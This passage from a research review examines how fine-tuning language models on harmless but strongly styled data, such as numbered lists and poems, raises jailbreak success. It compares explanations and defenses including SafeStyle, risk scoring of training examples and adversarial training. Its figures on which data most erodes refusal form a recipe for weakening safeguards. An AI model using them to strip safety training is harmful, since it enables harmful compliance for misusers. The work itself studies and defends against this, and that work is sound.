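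The variation can be larger with small datasets. The standard deviation over five runs was 8.6 points for He and colleagues' 100 random Alpaca examples and 17.5 points for 100 problems from a math dataset. A difference of 10 points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

The 68-point gap between the Structure and Poem sets on GPT-4o is much too large to dismiss in this way, and similar gaps appear in the other models. The smaller differences are less certain. Llama 2's ASR was 6 points lower after fine-tuning on poems than on random data, which is too small a difference to show that poems are safer. The three damaging sets also rank differently from model to model, and some of that variation may be chance.

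Results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also change over time. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was safer on average after training on Alpaca or Dolly than before, and they saw in the training log that OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it. Zhao and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o-mini, and their 0% after random data fits this result. OpenAI can change its checks at any time, so a developer who repeated the Structure experiment might not get 75.2%.

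### Training and testing in the same style

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao and colleagues varied the style of both the training data and the harmful requests. They prepared several versions of 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. One version kept the original wording, one removed the style wording, and the others asked for a list or a poem at the beginning or end of the instruction. GPT-4o answered every version. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one style at a time and tested it on the harmful requests from their survey, written in each style. They ran the experiment three times.

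Every kind of training raised the ASR, and the original, varied wording raised it least overall. The increase was sharp when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training data. Models trained on lists also became more likely to comply with requests in other styles, and had the largest increase overall. Whether the style phrase came first or last made little difference.

The researchers then replaced half or all of the styled examples with style-free versions of the same instructions. The more they replaced, the less the ASR rose. These versions are a better control than random data because the subject matter and number of examples stay the same, so the difference must come from the style.

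A second experiment used 10,000 examples per style and three models. The table shows the percentage-point change in ASR on harmful requests in the style of the training data.

| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
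| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Poems did more damage than lists in all three models, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' results, but the tests were different. Zhao and colleagues trained models to answer in verse when the prompt didn't ask for it, then gave them plain harmful requests. Xiao and colleagues put "Write a poem to" in both the training prompts and the harmful requests, so their models could learn to answer requests containing that phrase, including harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues' training prompts had no such cue.

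Zhao and colleagues' poem experiment is closer to the cases where Xiao and colleagues trained on poems and tested on another style. The increase in those cases was smaller than when the styles matched, so the two studies are broadly consistent. Both also found that the damage from training on lists extends to requests that don't ask for a list.

As in the survey's test with added style phrases, some of the increase for poems, news stories and legal documents may come from answers that wouldn't help anyone do harm.

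Fine-tuning on harmless data with a strong style seems to have two effects, and the dominant-feature idea fits only the second well. First, a model can learn to comply when a request contains a familiar style phrase. This is an association between a cue and a response, and it doesn't require the style to overpower anything. Second, fine-tuning on lists weakens refusal more widely, even when the request contains no such cue, which is closer to dominance.

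A match in style between the training data and the test requests can't fully explain why training on lists is so damaging. Many standard harmful requests already ask for a list, which might account for some of the damage. But when Xiao and colleagues replaced the style wording in their test requests, training on lists still raised the ASR on other styles.

### Explanations that don't depend on a dominant style

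Fine-tuning on data with no obvious style can still make a model much easier to jailbreak. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the full Dolly dataset, its ASR rose by 41.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the full Alpaca dataset. Both are general collections of instructions. The dominant-feature idea doesn't clearly explain the difference, so there must be at least one other cause.

**Forgetting.** If models forget their safety training, unfamiliar data should do the most damage, because learning it requires larger changes. Fraser and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. It became much less harmful than a model trained on the original answers, which supports the idea that new material matters more than the fine-tuning process itself. But unfamiliarity can't be enough, because Zhao and colleagues' poems did little damage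 even though poems are also unlike a chat model's usual answers.

**Shallow alignment.** If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, data that replaces the usual refusal opening should do the most damage. He and colleagues suggested this as one reason for their results, since training on lists may shift the first words from an apology to the number 1. Xiao and colleagues' experiments test this more directly, because they included a training method that limits how much the model can change its predictions for the first few tokens. With this limit, training on poems changed the ASR on poem requests by less than 1 point in all three models, compared with an increase of 28 to 39 points without it. The models still gained most of the improvement in writing poems, so the limit didn't work merely by preventing them from learning.

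The one clear exception was Gemma trained on Shakespearean English, whose ASR rose by 26.7 points with the limit and 16.0 without it. Shallow alignment alone also doesn't explain why lists do more damage than poems, since neither normally opens with an apology. The most likely additional assumption is that, as with the suffixes, lists share a first token, unlike poems.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety more when the new data resembles the examples used for safety training. If so, the same list data should be dangerous for one model and fairly safe for another, depending on each model's safety data.

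To test this, they safety-trained Llama 2 base models on the safety examples most or least similar to the later fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the models and measured the share of harmful answers. For a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to summarize conversations, the share was 10.33 points higher with similar safety data than with dissimilar data. For the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100 list examples, the share rose from about 7% to 74.33% with similar safety data and to 71.67% with dissimilar data (using the larger of two amounts of safety data). Similarity therefore accounts for less than 3 points of an increase of more than 60, and a gap that small could easily be due to the random seed.

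In the same study, Hsiung and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had received none of their safety examples. List data raised its share of harmful answers from 63.33% to 79.00%, while the full Alpaca dataset lowered it to 55.33%. List data therefore seems to encourage compliance even in a model with little safety training to lose. This fits the idea that lists push a model toward giving instructions better than the idea that fine-tuning makes it forget its safety training.

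**Drift in the parameters.** He and colleagues' other suggestion concerns gradients. For a small training step of size η on a harmless example *z*, the loss on a harmful example *z′* falls by approximately

$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z),\, \nabla\ell(z') \big\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely. The cosine between them was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for math problems and about −0.04 for random data. These values are small, but random data at least ranks last, as expected.

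This works less well as a full explanation. He et al. found that fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data still led to an attack success rate of 53.1%. Selection became reliable only when they also compared each example with safe answers to the same harmful requests.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the parameters through the whole of training instead of a single step. They first fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and took the resulting change in its parameters as a "danger" direction **V**. They then trained the original model on harmless data and measured how far its parameters θ had moved along that direction by step *t*:

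$$p(t) = \frac{\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\, \mathbf{V}\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{V}\rVert}$$

This distance grew steadily in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, while safety declined. If this explanation is right, a style reduces safety only if learning it moves the parameters in a dangerous direction.

The researchers ranked individual examples by how much each one pushed the parameters toward danger rather than safety. They then trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 1,000 Dolly examples from different parts of the ranking. The ASR was 71.27% for the riskiest set and 2.55% for the least risky. The ranking also worked when they computed it on Llama and used it on Qwen. By contrast, He and colleagues' gradient method ranked the Dolly examples in the wrong order for Qwen. The ASR was 3.45% for the set it ranked riskiest and 15.64% for the set it ranked least risky.

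However, the danger direction may not be specific to danger. Both the harmful and the harmless examples teach the model to answer whatever the user asks, so the two kinds of training would move the model partly in the same direction anyway. Wang and colleagues also measured movement along a safety direction and found almost none, but they obtained that direction with a different training method, which might explain part of the contrast. Measuring movement along a direction learned from a separate set of harmless examples would show how much of the drift is ordinary instruction-following.

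*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives another reason drift is hard to prevent. Early training steps may not affect safety at all, but later steps can curve toward directions that do.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the late layers that turn that recognition into a refusal. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on only 100 harmless examples, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The results were similar whether the examples were random or had gradients that conflicted strongly or weakly with safety.

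To see what had changed, they converted the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. They then compared the best score among typical refusal tokens *R* with the best among typical compliance tokens *C*:

$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

The model tends to refuse if its refusal score exceeds its compliance score at the last layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned models showed that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. The fine-tuned model evidently could still refuse, since a few safety examples restored refusal, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without retraining.

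This is close to the dominant-feature idea, because one signal outweighs another that is still present. But the dominant signal here is general compliance, and random data was enough to strengthen it. That conflicts with the small effect of random data on GPT-4o. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues did the safety training themselves, probably less thoroughly than OpenAI, so a small change of any kind could make compliance dominant.

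A margin could also explain why, in Wang and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B's safety score fell more after its parameters' movement toward danger had slowed. The score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early movement, then dropped below 1 during the slower movement. If each step lowers the margin a little on every harmful request, few answers change until many of the margins are close to zero, and then a small further step changes many at once.

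*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmless data can also teach a model to reverse its refusals in general, although this probably matters less for ordinary prompts, which models rarely refuse.

Several of these explanations could be true together. To compare them, one could fine-tune the same open model on the Structure and Poem sets and measure both scores in the margin on plain harmful requests. If the refusal score stayed the same after both, and only fine-tuning on lists raised the compliance score above it, the list style would be overpowering a refusal that the model could still produce. If fine-tuning on lists lowered the refusal score instead, the damage would look more like forgetting, and dominance would be the wrong description.

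## Defenses that change the training data

A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can't assume that it will keep refusing harmful requests. The developer can try to remove the damaging examples or add others that counteract them, but both require some idea of what to look for. Zhao and colleagues think existing defenses are probably inadequate, because a model may contain many harmless features that can override refusal. If they are right, a defense that works against one feature may do little against another.

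### Filtering for harmful content

The most obvious precaution is to have a classifier check each training example and drop any that it flags as harmful. This stops the crudest attacks, which use openly harmful examples. The research institute Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which ten such examples were enough to override many of a chat model's safeguards, at a cost of $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

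In a dataset like Structure, however, the classifier has nothing to flag. An answer about the capital of France is harmless whether it comes in numbered points or in prose. The damage comes from the pattern that a thousand such answers share and from how a particular model responds to it, and a classifier that scores one example at a time measures neither. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 remove harmful pairs from the Structure set before training on it, so their success rates come from models trained on data that had already been filtered.

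In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues tested this. They built a dataset of harmless instructions and answers meant to weaken refusal, then ran Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, over it and several other datasets. Llama Guard flagged none of their examples and 0.6% of those in an ordinary version of Alpaca. After fine-tuning on each dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to AdvBench requests averaged 2.82 out of 5 for harmfulness with their dataset, 1.13 with Alpaca, and 4.64 with openly harmful data. Llama Guard therefore flagged fewer examples in the harmless dataset that did more damage. It flagged none partly because the researchers had already removed the 8.7% of pairs that a different classifier labeled harmful, but developers who filter their data also remove such pairs.

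A filter could instead look for risky formats, most obviously lists. Removing every list would discard useful data, because users often want lists. It would also leave other causes in place, since fine-tuning on math questions weakened refusal too in the experiments by He and colleagues.

### Scoring the risk of each example

A more flexible approach is to estimate how much each example would weaken refusal, whatever its content. He and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, both starting from a few known harmful examples.

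Representation matching compares internal states. It takes the model's last hidden state at the end of each answer and ranks harmless examples by how close their states are to those of the harmful ones. Gradient matching compares the changes that examples would make to the model's parameters. It gives an example *z* the score

$$\text{score}(z) = \langle \mathbf{g}(z), \bar{\mathbf{g}}_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{g}(z), \bar{\mathbf{g}}_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

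where **g**(*z*) is the gradient for the first few tokens of the answer. The other two terms are average gradients for the same harmful requests, paired with harmful answers in one case and safe answers in the other. A high score means that learning *z* should make harmful answers more likely and safe ones less so. The researchers scaled the gradients to a common length, because otherwise the method favored short answers.

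The table shows the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen in different ways. GSM8K is a collection of school math problems.

| Dataset | Random | Riskiest by representation | Riskiest by gradient | Least risky by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | 8.2% | 31.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |
| GSM8K | 41.0% | 18.3% | 53.4% | 19.4% |

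The last column matters most for a defense, because a developer would keep the examples that seem least risky. Gradient matching did well on Alpaca. On Dolly, the examples it ranked safest did more damage than random ones, but results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. Representation matching ranked the GSM8K examples backwards: those it ranked least risky led to a success rate of 47.3%, and those it ranked riskiest led to 18.3%.

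Gradient matching roughly halved the damage from GSM8K. Fine-tuning on random problems raised the model's math accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0%, while the least risky problems raised it to 19.2%, less than a third of that small gain. He et al. consider the two results similar and count the method as a success. The differences are too small to be sure of, and it is unclear whether the method removes the risk or mostly removes the examples that teach the model something.

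The method that Wang and colleagues proposed in May 2026 in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (by a different team from *Safety Offset Learning*) uses whole training runs as its reference points. It has three steps:

1. Take the danger direction, which comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples, and a safety direction, which comes from training on data that favors safe answers.
2. Compute the change Δ*W*(*z*) that a single training step on each harmless example would make.
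3. In every part *m* of the network that training alters, measure how much more closely this change aligns with the danger direction than with the safety direction, and add up the results:

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z), V^{\text{danger}}_m\big) - \cos\big(\Delta W_m(z), V^{\text{safety}}_m\big)\Big]$$

The researchers divided the ranking into five levels and trained on 1,000 examples from each. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the attack success rates from the most dangerous level to the safest were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. With the gradient method of He and colleagues, it did so in one of six. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also worked for the larger Qwen3-32B, where the rate fell from 28.91% to 2.00%. They were less useful for Llama-3.1-8B, which still complied with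 28.00% of harmful requests after training on the examples they ranked safest.

As one baseline, the researchers ranked examples with a reward model, a program trained to rate the safety of answers. The gap in attack success between its riskiest and least risky levels averaged 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for their own method. Safety ratings therefore carry information even about harmless data, perhaps because they respond to tone or format as well as subject matter. This complicates the case against judging data by its content, although a filter that only passes or rejects examples discards most of that information. The reward model was erratic between the extremes, so it would be a poor guide for choosing a cutoff.

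Neither group tested removing the riskiest part of a large dataset and training on the rest, which is closest to what a developer would do. The newer method also needs access to the model's parameters, a supply of harmful examples, and a well-chosen starting point. When the researchers computed the scores from a less sensitive starting point, the success rate for the examples ranked riskiest dropped from 71.27% to 38.36%, so the ranking missed much of the risk.

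Scoring examples one at a time may also work poorly when one style dominates the training data. Xiao and colleagues found that replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones reduced the damage, so the risk of a numbered list seems to depend on how many other numbered lists accompany it. The method gives the list the same score regardless. Scoring the Structure and Poem sets would be an easy way to check how much this matters. If the Structure examples scored much higher, the method would be detecting whatever makes lists more dangerous than verse. If the scores were similar, it would be missing one of the clearest effects in this literature.

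### SafeStyle

Instead of removing lists or poems, a developer can show the model that it should still refuse when a harmful request asks for one. This is the idea behind SafeStyle, the defense that Xiao and colleagues proposed in *When Style Breaks Safety*. It works as follows:

1. Find the style wording in the fine-tuning prompts. If the prompts all ask for poems, this is trivial. For a mixed dataset, GPT-4o extracts the style phrases, and the developer samples ten common word pairs from them.
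2. Take 50 safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, and rewrite them to include the same style wording.
3. Add them to the fine-tuning data and train as usual.

The researchers tested SafeStyle on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B, using 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles. Safety examples made up about 0.5% of the data. They compared SafeStyle with five other defenses, two of which also add safety examples but don't match the style in the same way.

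The table gives averages over the six styles for Llama-3.1-8B, with poems shown separately. Changes in attack success are in percentage points, measured on harmful requests in the style of the training data. Usefulness is the change in how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on harmless prompts in that style, corrected for length.

| Defense | Attack success, all styles | Attack success, poems | Usefulness |
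|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.6 | +39.4 | +9.4 |
| Freezing layers linked to safety | +18.4 | +25.3 | +7.2 |
| Safety instructions added only at run time | +5.1 | +11.2 | +6.3 |
| Safety examples paraphrased to resemble the data | +4.8 | +22.4 | +9.1 |
| Safety examples in their original wording | +3.2 | +16.6 | +9.4 |
| Limiting changes to the first few tokens | −1.0 | +0.6 | +6.6 |
| SafeStyle | −10.7 | −1.5 | +8.9 |

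SafeStyle left the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning, with a loss of about half a point of usefulness. The safety improvement held in all 18 combinations of model and style. Across all the tests, including two with real datasets, SafeStyle's average rank for usefulness was fourth among the seven options, so it does reduce usefulness, but only modestly. Adding more safety examples lowered attack success further but also reduced usefulness more, which is why the researchers settled on 50.

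The average change of −10.7 points somewhat overstates SafeStyle's benefit. Llama was already easy to jailbreak with requests for Shakespearean English, and SafeStyle lowered the success rate of those requests by 34 points. Without this style, the average change is −6.1 points, which is still better than any of the alternatives. However, most of the protection came from including safety examples at all. Safety examples in their original wording cut the average increase from 34.6 points to 3.2.

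Matching the style made the most difference for poems. Safety examples in other wording left an increase of 16.6 points, while safety examples that asked for poems eliminated the increase. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches the model to comply when it sees a familiar request for a style, so refusals of prompts without that request do little to break the association.

The exact wording of the cue seems to matter less than its meaning. Training on prompts that began "Create a list to" also made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared the word "Create" but didn't ask for a list. The safety examples may therefore need to include only a few common phrases, not every way of asking for a list.

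Matching the style mattered less on ordinary mixed data. Fine-tuning on Dolly alone caused a 41.6-point rise in Llama. With safety examples in their original wording added, there was a 3.7-point drop instead, and with SafeStyle the drop was 4.5 points. The two methods differed by less than one point for every model on Dolly, and by about 1 to 6 points on Alpaca. Someone fine-tuning on broad instruction data would get much of the benefit from any reasonable set of safety examples, while someone training a model to write only legal documents has more reason to match the style.

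### When the harmful style was not foreseen

SafeStyle can find style phrases automatically, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which styles are dangerous. But an attacker may ask for a style that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain. To test this case, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on either news stories or legal documents and then tried harmful requests in their original wording and in all six styles.

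After training on legal documents with no defense, attack success on the original requests rose by 52.3 points. With SafeStyle, it fell by 0.9 points on those requests and by 1.5 points over the six styles. This is good protection, but all five alternatives also kept the change on the original requests between −0.6 and +1.1 points. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer SafeStyle for unforeseen styles. Training on news stories with no defense raised attack success by only 0.8 points on the original requests and 1.6 points over the six styles, so a defense had little to prevent. The six-style average also includes the style used in training, so it doesn't isolate unfamiliar styles.

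SafeStyle has no style phrase to copy when a style appears in the answers but not in the prompts, as in Zhao and colleagues' Structure set. Ordinary safety examples might still protect the model, as they mostly did against lists. One could also write the refusals as numbered points, so that starting an answer with "1." no longer implied compliance. The Structure set would be a demanding test of both ideas, because it did so much damage to models that random data barely affected.

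Tone, level of detail and a habit of explaining procedures are even harder to extract as phrases. If the harmful feature in the Structure set is "give instructions" rather than "use a list", a defense that matches visible formats would target the wrong feature.

### Training on attacks

Developers can also train a model to refuse when someone is attacking it. In adversarial training, a search program finds inputs that jailbreak the current model, the developer pairs them with refusals, and training makes those refusals more likely. The search then starts again on the updated model. For suffixes, the aim is roughly

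$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{s \in S}\; -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid q, s)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *q* is a harmful request and *S* is the set of suffixes that the search can find. The objective places no requirement on the model's behavior with suffixes outside *S*.

Whether the protection extends to other kinds of suffix depends on how the model learns to refuse. In an invented example, a model complies whenever the push from a suffix exceeds a refusal strength of 5. A list suffix has a push of 7, and a suffix for BASIC programs has a push of 8. Training against the list suffix could reduce the push from lists to 3, but the BASIC suffix would still work. Or it could raise the refusal strength to 10, which would stop both. Either change stops the list suffix, so training against lists alone could produce either one.

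Adversarial training can therefore also test competing explanations of why suffixes work. If every suffix succeeds in the same way, such as by taking over attention just before the answer, training on some suffixes should protect against most others. If many separate features can each override refusal, the protection should be patchy. The poem results suggest patchy protection, since refusals in other wording left a large weakness, but they are only indirect evidence about suffixes because they concern fine-tuning and requests for a style.

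*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) aims for broader protection by teaching reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to analyze attacks. An attacking program rewrites 1,000 harmful requests until each one jailbreaks DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model. DeepSeek-V3.2 then explains, for each rewritten request, what it is meant to obtain, how the wording hides that purpose and why a refusal is right. A smaller model trains on these explanations and the refusals that follow them.

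For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful prompts fell from 66.7% to 6.7%. Average accuracy on math, science and general knowledge tests stayed about the same, at 64.7% before and 65.2% after. Some models lost more accuracy, including the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, which dropped about 10 points on school math problems.

The explanations were essential. When the researchers trained the model on the same 1,000 successful attacks with only the refusals, the average attack success rate was still 62.6%. Leaving out any one of the three parts of the explanation gave rates between 30% and 34%. A separate baseline that trained on 1,000 examples with a fixed refusal pattern did better than the refusal-only training, at 27.4%, but the comparison is rough because the two differ in more than their prompts.

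Shen and colleagues also tested attacks they had not used to make the training data. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, GCG's success rate fell from 29.75% to 1.25%, and the success rates of two methods that automatically rewrite prompts fell from around 40% to 1.25%. The training data consisted of readable rewrites, so protection against GCG's gibberish suffixes would be strong evidence that the defense generalizes.

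However, the drop in the GCG rate from 29.75% to 1.25% does not show that the training stopped suffixes from overriding refusal, because the original model seldom refused even without a suffix. With no attack, it gave unsafe answers to 79.75% of HarmBench requests. That is higher than its rate with GCG, so either the suffixes made it less compliant or the two tests scored answers differently. The fixed refusal pattern also brought the GCG rate down to 3.75%, so even if the GCG figures are reliable, the explanations account for little of the improvement.

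The researchers' own attacking program, which can keep adapting, still succeeded on 18.0% of requests after training, down from 72.75%. It needed about nine turns on average, up from five.

Qi and colleagues' training on harmful openings provides better evidence about GCG. It used no suffixes but cut GCG's success on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. Llama 2 refused reliably without an attack, so the drop reflects resistance to suffixes. This suggests that suffixes depend partly on a shared weakness that general training can reduce, though a sizable part of their effect remains. One could test whether separate features cause the remaining effect by training a model against GCG suffixes until they stop working, then extracting new suffixes from the Structure and BASIC datasets.

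### What providers check

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can check both the training data and the finished model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks for OpenAI models on Azure. Before training, an automatic system scans the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails if the system finds too much. After training, another system holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks its release if too many answers are harmful.

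According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company similarly tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. It also screens training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that the system rejected a clean file as unsafe, and another objects that a dataset can be blocked a month after someone has invested in preparing it. A few complaints don't establish an error rate, but a stricter content filter can reject some harmless data and still miss the harmless data that weakens refusal.

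Testing the finished model suits this problem much better, because it measures the damage directly and doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Its success still depends on the thresholds and test prompts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service and obtained a model that complied with 99.2% of harmful requests, so the checks in force at the time either did not cover such a model or did not stop it. Tests that use only plain requests could also miss a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests that ask for a poem. A provider could reduce this risk by testing each model in the styles common in its training data, much as SafeStyle matches its safety examples to those styles.

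Outside researchers will soon be unable to repeat the experiments on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo will shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and their fine-tuned versions will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's guide now lists only GPT-4.1 models for this kind of training, even for current customers.

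OpenAI said in an email, quoted by the software company Tessl, that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats well enough without it. Teaching a model a format was one of the main uses of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closing the service also removes a common way of weakening refusal by accident. The closure doesn't protect open models, which anyone can still fine-tune without a provider's checks.

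### Measures that work while the model runs

Run-time defenses do not require predicting which styles will be harmful. Hijacking suppression weakens unusually strong contributions to the template tokens, whatever they represent, and steering along concept directions pushes the model back toward refusal. Microsoft applies content filters by default to most of the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI may restrict users whose requests suggest dangerous work in biology or chemistry. A filter applied to the model's answer can in principle detect dangerous instructions in a list, a poem or a BASIC program, although unusual formats may make it less accurate.

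Xiao and colleagues' comparison included one simple run-time defense, the added safety instructions. For Llama, these limited the average increase in attack success to 5.1 points without any change to the training data, but they protected less well than SafeStyle and reduced usefulness more. More elaborate run-time defenses might do better. The main disadvantage of run-time defenses is that a person who downloads an open model can leave them out, although a company can enforce them on a model it hosts. Safety training, by contrast, stays in the parameters, at least until the next round of fine-tuning.
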